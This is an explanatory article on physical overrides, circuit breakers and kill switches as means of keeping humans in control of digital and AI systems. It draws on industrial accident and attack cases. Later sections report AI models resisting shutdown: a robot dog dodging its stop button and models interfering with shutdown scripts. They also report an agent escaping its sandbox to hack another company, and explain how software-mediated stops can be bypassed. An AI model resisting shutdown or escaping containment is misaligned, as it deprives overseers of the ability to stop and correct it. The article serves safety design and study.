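# Physical overrides and analog circuit breakers for human control of digital and AI systems

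## What is a physical override, and why has it been proposed for AI?

A physical override is a control that lets a person stop, limit or take over a machine without going through the machine's software. It can be a switch, a relay, a hand valve or a brake cable. Factories and railways used such controls long before they had computers, and since 2026 proposals for keeping people in charge of AI-run systems have included them.

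A switch in the wire that powers a mobile phone's radio would be a physical override, but aeroplane mode is not. Aeroplane mode is a software-mediated control, which takes effect only if a program reads the command and acts on it. When the owner taps the icon, the operating system interprets the touch and another program instructs the radio chips to stop transmitting. If the operating system is faulty, or an intruder controls it, the screen can show the aeroplane icon while the radio goes on transmitting. The switch would be hardwired, meaning that a fixed electrical or mechanical path connects it to the thing it controls, with no program in between. Opening it would cut the radio's power, and no program could then make it transmit.

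### Where a person can break the chain

Most automatic machines have a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor measures something, and the controller (today usually a computer) compares the measurement with a target and issues a command. The actuator, such as a motor, valve or brake, carries out the command by acting on the world. For example, when a pump fills a water tank, a float measures the level, the controller determines whether the tank needs water, and an electric motor drives the pump.

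If the program fails and the pump keeps running with the tank full, an operator can intervene at several points. A stop command typed on the controller's screen goes through the software, so it may fail for the same reason the pump is still running. Unplugging the controller stops a motor that needs a continuous signal, but not one that stays on until it receives an "off" signal. Opening a switch in the motor's own supply cable stops the pump whatever the controller commands. Closing a hand valve in the pipe stops water from reaching the tank, even if the pump keeps running. Disconnecting the float is the worst choice, because the controller still runs the motor but can no longer detect the water level. In general, the closer the break is to the actuator, the fewer other parts have to work for it to succeed.

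In this layout, an AI system is either the controller or a planner that gives a conventional controller its targets. The switch in the motor cable works the same way whether the controller runs twenty lines of code or a large neural network, which is most of the idea's appeal for AI. The idea is more limited for an AI model that writes code or sends messages, because it has no motor. The nearest equivalents to the motor cable are the network connection and power supply of the computers the model runs on.

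Engineers plan for a safe state, the condition in which a system does the least harm after an intervention. This state is not always "off", because stopping an aircraft's engines in flight does a great deal of harm, even though stopping a water pump does little.

### How an electrical circuit breaker works

The most common analogy in the proposals for AI is the electrical circuit breaker, a switch that opens by itself when the current is excessive. According to the manufacturer ABB, Hugo Stotz patented the resettable miniature version in 1924. It combines two tripping mechanisms because current can be excessive in two ways.

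When too many appliances overload a circuit, the cable in the wall slowly warms. Inside the breaker, the same current passes through or beside a strip made of two metals bonded together. The metals expand at different rates, so the strip bends as it warms until it releases a latch, and a spring pulls the contacts apart. The heat produced each second grows with the square of the current (P = I²R, where I is the current and R the resistance), so doubling the current quadruples the heating and the breaker trips much sooner. A brief, small excess doesn't heat the strip enough to trip the breaker.

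A short circuit, in which a live wire touches its return path, can multiply the current many times over almost at once, and waiting for metal to warm would be too slow. The breaker therefore also has an electromagnet, a coil that carries the circuit's current. Its pull is too weak to open the latch at ordinary currents but strong enough during a short circuit. ABB puts the time to switch off at about 10 milliseconds.

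The dangerous current itself supplies the heat or magnetic force that trips the breaker, without any computation. The breaker cuts off only its own circuit, so the kitchen can lose power while the bedroom lights stay on. Once someone has removed the fault, anyone can push the lever back to restore power. By extension, people use "circuit breaker" for any control that cuts off one part of a system to protect the rest.

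A device called a circuit breaker may still contain software. ABB now sells a breaker for data centres and factories, the Emax 3, with sensors, analytical algorithms and remote data sharing, and advertises its cybersecurity certificate, which a breaker tripped by a bimetal strip would not need. Stock exchanges also use the term for a halt in trading after a steep fall in prices, programmers for code that stops calling a failing service, and AI researchers for a method that interrupts a model's internal processing when it heads towards harmful output.

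### Three ways to sort overrides

These controls differ in whether the command travels by a physical path or through software, whether a person triggers the control or it acts automatically, and whether it stops one function or everything. These three properties vary independently, as some familiar controls show.

| Control | Path | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane mode | Software-mediated | Person | The phone's radios |
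| Switch in the radio's supply wire | Physical | Person | The radio |
| Household circuit breaker | Physical | Excess current, or a hand on the lever | One circuit |
| Door switch on a microwave oven | Physical | Automatic, when the door opens | The microwaves |
| Hardwired emergency stop on a factory press | Physical | Person | Hazardous motion |
| Spending limit on an AI agent's account | Software-mediated | Automatic | Further payments |
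| Main switch of a building | Physical | Person | All mains power |

An emergency stop is a control on a machine that halts hazardous motion after a single human action. An interlock, such as the oven's door switch, prevents an action unless a safety condition is met. Strictly, an interlock or a self-tripping breaker is a safeguard and becomes an override only when a person operates it. But safeguards and overrides often use the same hardware, and designers choose between them.

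The public debate about AI has mostly concerned the kill switch, a control that shuts a whole system down. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer for policymakers from the research centre CSET, uses the term more loosely for any means of rapidly shutting down processes that seem to be causing harm, and cites refineries and chemical plants as places where such systems are standard. The narrower sense is worth keeping because it distinguishes a kill switch from a bounded intervention, an override that limits or stops one function for a time and leaves the rest running. A physical control can be bounded in this way, as when a household circuit breaker cuts power to one circuit and leaves the others on.

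### Before 2026: analog parts and safety brakes

The case for keeping something non-digital inside digital systems predates current AI models. Richard Danzig, US Navy secretary from 1998 to 2001, made it in the context of cyberattacks in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (Danzig, 2014), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. He argued that the qualities that make digital systems useful, such as complexity and ready communication, also let attackers in, so no amount of defence removes the risk. He proposed giving up some of the benefit on purpose. The executive summary, reproduced in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, recommends stripping critical systems down so that they do less and have fewer flaws. It also recommends building in humans and other "out-of-band" factors, by which Danzig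 meant anything outside the digital system itself.

Danzig gave the word "analog" more prominence a year later, when he presented the argument at a conference of the computing association USENIX in a talk on *Inherent Cyber Insecurity and Our National Security*. In his slides, *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2015), he presumes that critical systems are vulnerable and advises "Out of Band Subsystems (Use Analog & Humans)". An analog device works directly with a physical quantity, as when steam pressure moves a needle on a dial, without first turning it into numbers for a program. A plain on-off switch is not analog in that strict sense, but the distinction hardly matters for Danzig's purpose because neither device has code for an attacker to alter.

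In the interview *Danzig* (Walsh, 2015), Danzig recommended analog parts for power grids, steel mills and similar plants, where an attacker could make machinery destroy itself. He did not expect them to keep intruders out or protect secrets. He valued them mainly as instruments, because an analog gauge keeps showing the true state of the plant when an attacker has falsified the screens. This matters for any override that a person must trigger, since an operator whose screens show a normal plant has no reason to use it. Danzig advised regulators to let operations go digital but keep at least part of the safety system analog.

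A person could also be the out-of-band part. In Danzig's example, a computer issues new passwords automatically up to the usual number, but a person must review the requests if they suddenly reach ten times the normal rate. This is a bounded intervention with a human trigger, though if a program counts the requests, the arrangement is out-of-band only once the person takes over.

Danzig also warned against a digital "monoculture", in which everything runs on the same system and so has the same weaknesses. Safety engineers call this danger common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. The security analyst Dan Geer, who later argued for keeping manual mechanisms, also started from hidden interdependence in his Hoover Institution essay. Their advice points towards manual fallback, which means running a system by hand, with trained people and non-digital equipment,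 when its automation is lost or distrusted. Danzig conceded that a committed, well-resourced attacker could get around all of this, and claimed only that it would make attacks harder and perhaps easier to see.

In May 2023, Microsoft's *Governing AI* extended the idea to AI, proposing that the law require "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as electricity grids, water systems and city traffic. Governments would define which systems are risky enough to need them, developers would build the brakes in, and operators would test them regularly. The AI would run only in licensed data centres, which would have to provide a second, separate way to intervene if the measures in the application failed. The scheme would not cover office tools or customer-service agents, even when a power company used them.

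The document compares these brakes to household circuit breakers and to the lift brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated publicly in New York in 1854 by having the cable cut. Otis's brake worked independently of the cable, but Microsoft's proposal does not require that kind of independence. Its core design principle is that the AI system itself should be able to detect unintended consequences and "disengage or deactivate", and a company could meet that entirely in software, inside the system that has gone wrong. The second layer, in the data centre, is closer to independent, but the proposal does not call for a physical control there either. Microsoft raised the objection that a capable AI might work around its brakes, and answered it by citing outside tests, limited to 2023 models, in which GPT-4 and the Claude of that time were unable to evade human oversight.

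### The granular circuit breaker

On April 7, 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had survived for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. In the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. Anthropic gave the model to selected companies and more than 40 other organisations to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding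 Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and about 150 organisations were joining them. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for access to a later Mythos model.

The Linux example is the most relevant to overrides because whoever has complete control of a computer also controls what happens when someone presses a button that the computer reads.

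In *Claude Mythos and the Return of the Analog Circuit Breaker*, an essay for AAIH Insights, Martin Schmalzried (2026) draws the same lesson for everyday devices. He argues that Mythos exposed an existing flaw in their design, the assumption that digital control is enough. His main example is the phone. Aeroplane mode is a menu option that depends on the software its owner no longer trusts, manufacturers seal the battery in, and the power button often only opens another menu. In a serious breach, the owner has to unplug the Wi-Fi and find a pin to eject the SIM card. He finds the same pattern in connected cars, locks, cameras and industrial interfaces, and blames business models that depend on constant data collection, because a product earns less if its owner can disconnect it.

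He proposes two kinds of remedy. The first reduces exposure. Devices would stay offline by default, cars would plan routes and update themselves without leaving critical functions permanently open to remote attack, and industrial systems would allow remote monitoring without allowing remote control. These measures may be good security, but they are not overrides, and several would themselves run in software. The second kind consists of overrides. For transport, energy, health, industrial controls and home security, he wants hardware that can cut a device's connections, isolate a subsystem or return it to a trusted basic mode, through "dedicated, local, non-bypassable controls".

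He rejects a giant red "off" switch in favor of a "granular circuit breaker" for digital systems. Like a breaker in a house's electrical panel, it would stop one fault from spreading while leaving the rest of the system in place. It would give people "bounded human control" over the part that has gone wrong without losing everything else the system does. The argument is strongest where people depend on the system. If a hospital can stop a compromised infusion pump only by shutting down the whole network, it will hesitate, probably with good reason.

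The essay argues about design but does not present one, and its analogy with electrical breakers raises two difficulties. First, an electrical breaker responds to a single measurable quantity, the current, and nobody has a comparable quantity for what Schmalzried calls "digital spirals". Either a person must recognise the trouble in time or a program must detect it, which would make the override depend on software again. Second, a breaker can cut off the kitchen alone because an electrician gave the kitchen its own cable. In a modern car or phone, many functions share one processor, so there may be no separate wire for the function someone wants to stop. Engineers have to build in such granular control when they lay out the machine, which costs money.

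Worry about software containment reached a wider public in July 2026, when OpenAI admitted that one of its AI agents had escaped confinement during a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). The "sandboxes" meant to confine such models are separated digitally, not physically, whereas nuclear plants often cut systems off from the internet altogether (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Within two days Congress had a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) linked to the incident. The bill would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

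## Why would a hardware control still work when software has failed?

A law can require a developer to have a shutdown control, but the control is useful only if it still works after the system has failed, so the same fault must not disable both. A switch in the pump motor's supply cable usually meets this condition, but a stop command on the controller's screen often does not. The switch can also fail, for example if its contacts weld together, but a programming error would not cause that. A hardware control can help even if it is no more reliable than the software, because the two fail for different reasons.

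Geer argues in *A Rubicon* (2018) that the remedy depends on the cause of the failure. When parts wear out, an identical spare is enough, since two pumps rarely wear out on the same day. Against an intelligent opponent, he thinks an identical spare makes matters worse, because the method that breaks the first copy also breaks the second. Only diversity helps there, meaning different mechanisms that do the same job but don't share ways of failing. Geer holds that old manual mechanisms almost never share failure paths, while software mechanisms almost always do, often through dependencies nobody can see. Even rival suppliers may not provide real diversity. He cites Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws found in the processors of all the leading chipmakers, and compares them to a trait that unrelated species evolve under the same pressures.

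Geer concludes that a country needs an "accessible, continuously exercised analog option", and he backed a Senate bill, since enacted, on analog controls for the power grid. He concedes that manual methods are often inefficient. But society has already paid for those that survive, and he thinks rebuilding them after they had decayed would cost more than any country could raise. He argues from principle, without failure statistics, and "almost always" is his own judgement. It also overrates hardware in one respect, since two mechanical devices of the same make, with the same poor maintenance, can easily fail together.

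### How much is independence worth?

Suppose a plant has two safeguards, and each fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. How often both fail together depends on how many of those failures share a cause.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both fail | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01² | once in 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0099² | once in 5,050 |
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009² | once in 925 |
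| All | 0.01 | once in 100 |

In the 10% row, the first term is the chance that a shared cause disables both safeguards (0.001), and the second is the chance that both fail separately (0.000081). The shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total, though it causes only a tenth of each device's failures. Adding a third safeguard exposed to the same cause would improve the result only from once in 925 to about once in 1,000, while halving the shared part to 5% would improve it to about once in 1,700. If all failures are shared, the second safeguard does not reduce the risk.

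These calculations suit accidents better than attacks. An attacker looks for the shared cause of failure and triggers it on purpose, so the last row is the realistic one for two copies of the same program.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

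The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a target that converted it into X-rays. A turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path for each mode. The danger was that the machine could produce the strong beam while the turntable was in position for shallow tumours.

AECL's earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, were conventional accelerators with a computer added for convenience. They could run without the computer and kept their own hardware interlocks. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored how the electron beam was spread. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware, leaving many of the checks to software. In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming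 errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them and that programs do not wear out. But a design error is present in every copy of a program from the start. AECL also put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without giving a reason for the figure.

On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a man for his ninth treatment. She typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and moved quickly through the other fields. The screen showed "beam ready" and she started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It indicated that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed.

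The patient was alone in a shielded room, with the video monitor unplugged and the audio monitor broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the operator pressed the key. His doctors had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. He died five months later. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine, could not reproduce the malfunction, and reportedly said an overdose was impossible. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died.

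The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will by typing corrections quickly. Leveson and Turner explain that one part of the program read the prescription and set the beam's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it missed corrections made in that time. Another part, running concurrently, registered the correction and moved the turntable. This left the beam set up for X-rays and the turntable set up for electrons, and the software apparently had no check that compared the two.

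The Therac-20 contained the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on the Therac-20 there tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, and then not for months. Beginners edited the settings in unusual ways, and Borger found that certain editing sequences triggered the Tyler bug. The bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

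The two machines shared a programming error that killed people on one but only blew fuses on the other, which had independent hardware. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as accident records come, and it supports automatic interlocks more than manual switches. An emergency switch would have done little to help the operator, because the overdose was over in less than a second and her screen showed too small a dose. The Therac-20's fuses protected patients so well that nobody investigated the bug, and AECL reused some of that machine's routines in a machine without the same protection. A lack of accidents on a machine with an interlock is therefore poor evidence that a designer can safely remove the interlock.

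In November 1985, before either Tyler accident, the Canadian regulator requested hardware safeguards against software errors in the Therac-25. AECL recalled the machine in 1987 and added them. Yet thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* (2017) that where designers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

Even a true hardware backup does not cover every software failure. Leveson and Turner point out that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors, since most computer-related accidents begin with mistaken requirements, such as ones that overlook a possible condition. An engineer who builds a relay circuit to the same requirements will repeat the mistake.

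### Salem: two breakers, one cause

Hardware parts can also fail together from a single cause, as operators found in February 1983 at Salem 1, a nuclear reactor in New Jersey. Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. At Salem, the electric power that held the rods out of the core flowed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods.

Each breaker had two coils that could open it. The undervoltage coil released a latch when it lost current, and the shunt coil opened the breaker when it received current. The automatic protection system acted only on the undervoltage coil, while the operators' manual control acted on both.

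On February 22, with the reactor starting up at 20% power, the water level in the steam generators fell and the protection system signalled a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. Operators who had seen the level falling shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later, and nobody noticed that the automatic system had failed. On February 25, at 12% power, both breakers failed again, and the operators took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down. According to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, a paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), no US commercial reactor had previously failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal. Because power was low, no damage followed. A later NRC analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, estimated the chance of core damage from the two events together at 0.46%.

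The latches in the undervoltage mechanisms had jammed. The NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) lists wear, dirt, corrosion and lack of lubrication as likely contributors, and notes that the plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. The second breaker gave little protection because it had the same design and had been neglected in the same way. The undervoltage coil was designed to fail safe by opening the breaker when power was lost, but a stuck latch could keep the breaker closed.

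The manual shutdown worked because the control also sent current to the shunt coil. A button connected only to the undervoltage coils would have failed with them, so a person's involvement does not by itself explain the success. The plant's safety analysis had not relied on the shunt coil, and regulations did not require it to meet safety-grade standards. The shunt coil was also only partly independent of the undervoltage coils, since both types opened the same breakers and a fault in the main mechanism could have kept both from working.

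The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* records that the regulator afterwards told plants with reactors from Westinghouse (Salem's supplier) or Babcock & Wilcox to connect the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well. This gave the automatic system two different ways to trip the breakers, which previously only the operators had.

### Davis-Besse: a worm and an analog readout

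Twenty years later, software did fail at a nuclear plant. On January 25, 2003, the Slammer internet worm reached the network of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The NRC's *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003) traces the infection to a consultant's data line that bypassed the company's firewall. The worm's traffic overloaded the plant's network, and operators lost the display that summarises the reactor's safety readings for 4 hours and 50 minutes and the plant process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it.

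*An Effect-Centric Approach to Assessing the Risks of Cyber Attacks* (Choi, Gallagher and Harry, 2020) reports that an analog backup kept printing reliable safety readings throughout. Danzig later recommended this kind of instrument. The control and protection systems also kept working. The NRC (2003) said in a press release that its regulations require safety-related systems to be isolated from other systems or able only to send data to them.

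The episode is modest evidence for analog backups. The reactor was already shut down, nobody had aimed the worm at it, and the plant lost displays but not controls. The analog readout survived a failure that spread between computers, but the episode didn't test whether operators could run the plant from that readout.

Choi and colleagues also consider a deliberate attack. The Stuxnet malware ran centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant at between 0.2% and 130% of their normal speed while the control room's screens showed normal readings, and it destroyed about 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges. Choi and colleagues suggest that a mechanical trip that stops a motor when it turns too fast would have prevented the damage. That seems right for the overspeed, because malware cannot reprogram a mechanical trip, but the trip would not have reacted when the attackers slowed the machines down.

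The paper compares such defences by scoring each part of a system on the fraction of it that is digital, then multiplying the scores. One fully analog safeguard therefore brings the total to zero. The score measures only whether an attacker could hack every part, so Salem's latches would also have scored zero even though they jammed.

### What US nuclear rules ask for

In 1984 the NRC adopted a rule for cases in which a reactor should shut down but its rods do not drop. The current version in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram*, requires every pressurised water reactor, the most common type, to have separate equipment that starts the backup water supply and stops the turbine. This equipment must be independent of the normal shutdown system and different in kind from it. Reactors by Combustion Engineering and by Babcock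 & Wilcox must also have a second, different system for cutting power to the rods. The rule does not require this of Westinghouse reactors such as Salem's. Boiling water reactors must have a different way of inserting the rods and a system that can inject a boron solution, which absorbs neutrons even if no rod moves.

The two systems must be independent "from sensor output to the final actuation device". They may therefore share a sensor, and a wrong reading from it could affect both.

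The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) states that, apart from a few simple designs, engineers cannot fully test digital systems or know all the ways they might fail. Backup channels may therefore fail together if they share requirements, copies of software, or connections that nobody has identified. Choi and colleagues describe such a connection at the Hatch plant in 2008. An engineer updated a computer on the business network, and restarting it reset data on the control network. The control system registered the change as a sudden loss of reactor water and shut the reactor down. Unnecessary shutdowns like this one strain a plant, but a shared fault that prevented a necessary shutdown would be more dangerous.

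*Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) sets out the NRC's current policy on digital common-cause failure, which dates from 2023. An applicant must examine how a shared digital fault could affect the plant and show that each such fault is preventable, manageable or too minor to matter. If a fault is a significant risk and nothing else deals with it, the plant must have a different automatic or manual way to do the job. For critical safety functions, the main control room must also have displays and manual controls that the same fault is unlikely to disable.

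Those manual controls do not have to be hardwired. The NRC's staff had proposed that they "shall be hardwired", but a later NRC paper recounts that in 1993 the commissioners accepted this only as general guidance, to apply case by case where practical. An operator's backup switch may therefore send its command through a second computer with different software. A bug in the first computer's program probably would not affect the second, so this arrangement meets the policy's aim, but the control still depends on software. A skilled attacker might reach both computers, and the Triton malware has shown that attackers are willing to target safety controllers. Applicants may also propose a different approach if the plant would be equally safe.

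The regulator has practical reasons for this flexibility. Every additional system costs money, needs maintenance, and complicates the plant, which can create new faults. Old analog parts are also getting harder to replace. Choi and colleagues describe many older plants as hybrids, with digital control and analog protection, while the newest designs are digital throughout.

The rules are still moving in that direction. In November 2026 the NRC proposed changes to its guidance on digital upgrades. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the draft would remove wording that seemed to prevent plants from replacing their reactor protection systems with digital ones. Power Magazine describes a broader package from July that would allow risk-based alternatives to some long-standing prescriptive requirements. Even in the industry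 with perhaps the most developed rules on common-cause failure, regulators ask for diversity but let plants decide how much of it should be hardware.

### Analog parts also fail, and often silently

Salem's latches stuck without warning. A digital safety system can test itself every few seconds and raise an alarm if it finds a fault, but a relay that sits idle for years until it is needed looks the same whether or not it works. Someone has to operate it to find out, which engineers call proof testing.

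A simple formula shows how much depends on the interval between tests. Suppose a device develops hidden faults at a constant rate λ, and someone tests it after every interval T and repairs what they find. Just after a test, the chance that the device has failed is close to zero. It then rises steadily to about λT just before the next test, so the average over the interval is half of that:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

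If λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one fault in about 114 years of service, a part tested yearly (every 8,760 hours) has an average probability of about 0.4% of failing when someone needs it. The same part tested every five years has an average probability of about 2.2%, five times as high. If nobody ever tests it, the probability keeps rising.

The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. If a yearly test finds only 90% of faults and the rest stay hidden for a 20-year service life, the average rises from 0.4% to about 1.3%, and most of that 1.3% comes from the faults the test cannot detect.

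The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but the failure rate of Salem's breakers rose with wear. The plant tested each breaker's undervoltage mechanism every two months, which at the illustrative rate above would give an average failure probability of about 0.07%. Yet both breakers failed twice in four days. A breaker at the neighbouring Unit 2 had failed a test the previous August, and another failed in service on January 6. Technicians then cleaned and lubricated the mechanisms on both units, and the NRC later listed corrosion from improper lubrication that month among the possible causes. Both Unit 1 breakers worked on February 20, two days before their first failure. A successful test doesn't guarantee that a worn latch will work the next time.

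The plant also operated the breakers every week, but through the shunt coil. Those checks showed that the breakers could open, but not that the automatic signal could open them. A proof test has to use the same path as the emergency, from the sensor or button to the part that moves. More frequent testing is not always better. The NRC considered wear from frequent use the most probable cause of the failures, and it rejected the plant's plan to keep testing the shunt coils weekly, in favour of monthly tests.

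## When does a physical button still depend on software?

To test an override's whole path, an engineer first has to know where it goes, and the button's appearance doesn't show this. Two machines can have identical red buttons on identical yellow boxes. On one, pressing the button interrupts the current that keeps the motor's supply switched on. On the other, it changes the voltage at a computer's input, and the motor stops only if a program reads the change and acts on it.

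### Tracing the path from finger to actuator

The engineer starts at the button and follows the wiring to the motor, checking at each component whether it runs a program and what it does if it loses its signal or its power. For two typical buttons, the result looks like this:

| | Button on a safety relay | Button on a computer input |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing it | opens two contacts | closes one contact |
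| What happens next | two relays lose their current and spring open | a program reads the input and checks its rules |
| What stops the motor | the relays cut its supply | the program sends a stop command |
| If the button's wire has broken | the motor stops at once | pressing the button does nothing |
| If the computer has frozen | the button still works | the motor may keep running |

In the quickest test, shown in the last row, the engineer freezes the computer with its outputs on, in a safe setting, and then presses the button. Only the motor on the safety relay is sure to stop. Pressing the button while the computer is working proves little, because both motors stop.

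Many machines combine the two arrangements. The button cuts the power and also signals the computer, so that the program registers why the motor stopped. The signal does not make the button less independent of the software, as long as the button cuts the power without waiting for the program.

### How a safety relay works

A relay is a switch worked by an electromagnet. Current in a coil holds the contacts closed against a spring, and when the current stops, the spring opens them. A small current through the button can therefore control the much larger current to the motor. Engineers worry most about welding, which happens when heavy current melts the contact surfaces together so that the spring cannot part them.

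A safety relay uses two channels to guard against a relay welding shut. The button has two sets of contacts, each controlling its own relay, and the motor's current must pass through both relays. If one relay welds shut, the other still cuts the supply. But because the machine still stops normally, nobody learns that one channel has failed, and if the second relay also welds shut, the button can no longer stop the motor.

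Force-guided contacts reveal the first weld. Inside each relay, a rigid part links the main contacts to a monitoring contact, which can close only when the main contacts are open. If a main contact welds shut, the link holds the monitoring contact open. The machine's start circuit runs through the monitoring contacts of both relays, so after a weld the machine can still stop, but it cannot start again until someone replaces the relay.

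Each stop and restart is therefore a proof test. At the failure rate used earlier, testing a relay daily instead of yearly would cut its average failure probability from about 0.4% to about 0.001%.

The two relays are usually of the same make, though, so they can share a cause of failure, as Salem's breakers did. A current far above their rating could weld both at once. Some devices sold as "safety relays" also contain microprocessors. These can be very reliable, but their stop command passes through a program. Some machines also make a controlled slowdown before the relay cuts the power, because an instant stop would be dangerous.

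### A robot dog with a red button

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, used a software-mediated button in a demonstration. Its *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model that controlled a robot dog and was assigned to patrol a room. The model received images from the dog's camera and issued movement commands. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN".

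When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made this resistance rarer in simulation but did not eliminate it. The physical trials show that it can happen on a real machine, but ten trials are too few to estimate how often, since 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

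According to Palisade Research, pressing the button would shut the robot dog down "on the next action". The button therefore sent a signal that a program had to act on, and the model's movement commands also went through software. A relay in the battery lead would have cut the power without depending on the next action, and the model could not have closed the relay again. The robot would have stopped, though it might have fallen over. The demonstration is good evidence against connecting a stop button to software that the AI can influence, but it is not evidence that a model can defeat a physical override.

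Researchers disagree about why models behave this way. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that in earlier tests without a robot, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, notes that researchers at Google DeepMind attributed the results to ambiguous instructions rather than a drive for self-preservation. The cause matters a great deal for predicting what future models will do, but much less for wiring a button, because the robot dog keeps walking even if the stop failed only because the model misunderstood its instructions.

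A software stop can still work if the model cannot reach it. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) points out that a model's output becomes an action only when the program running the model executes it. That program is conventional software, and its operator can halt it by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. Perez concludes that a stop must rely on controls the AI agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. A hardwired switch is one way to meet that condition, and probably the easiest to check.

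### Triton and the key in the wrong position

Emergency shutdown equipment in industrial plants has a similar problem. The Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia used Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, which constantly check for unsafe conditions and stop the process without waiting for a person. E&E News, which reconstructed the case from interviews and unpublished documents, compares them to a household circuit breaker. They serve a similar purpose, but a Triconex controller relies on a program to determine when to trip, and an intruder can change that program.

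A physical key switch on each controller was meant to prevent that. *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes the switch's positions. On "Run", the controller runs the loaded program and normally rejects outside changes. On "Program", engineers can load a new program. "Remote" lets other computers change values but not the program's logic, and "Stop" halts the program. In principle, nobody could reprogram the controller without first going to it and turning the key.

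Intruders had entered the company's network by May 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022). In June, they accidentally shut down one safety controller, which halted the refinery. Schneider's engineers diagnosed a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted after a week with the intruders still inside the network. On August 4, six controllers triggered another shutdown, which lasted ten days, cost about $938,000 in revenue and led investigators to the malware, later named Triton.

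The keys had been in the "Program" position. The intruders could overwrite only the controllers left in that mode, E&E News reported, and Dragos concludes that the attack would have failed with the keys on "Run". Alarms had warned operators about the setting, but Idaho National Laboratory found that the operators dismissed them because the plant's procedures required only that someone acknowledge the alarms once a day. There can also be a practical reason to leave the key there. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, acknowledges that some plants have to reprogram their safety systems fairly often.

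The key also had a weakness that using it correctly would not have fixed. ICS-CERT found that once the malware was in a controller, an attacker on the safety network could use it "regardless of key switch position", so turning the key back to "Run" would not have stopped the attacker. This suggests that the key is an input to the controller's software and does not physically block anything. Dragos explains that on controllers from another manufacturer, Rockwell, the "Remote" position lets an engineer change the operating mode from a workstation.

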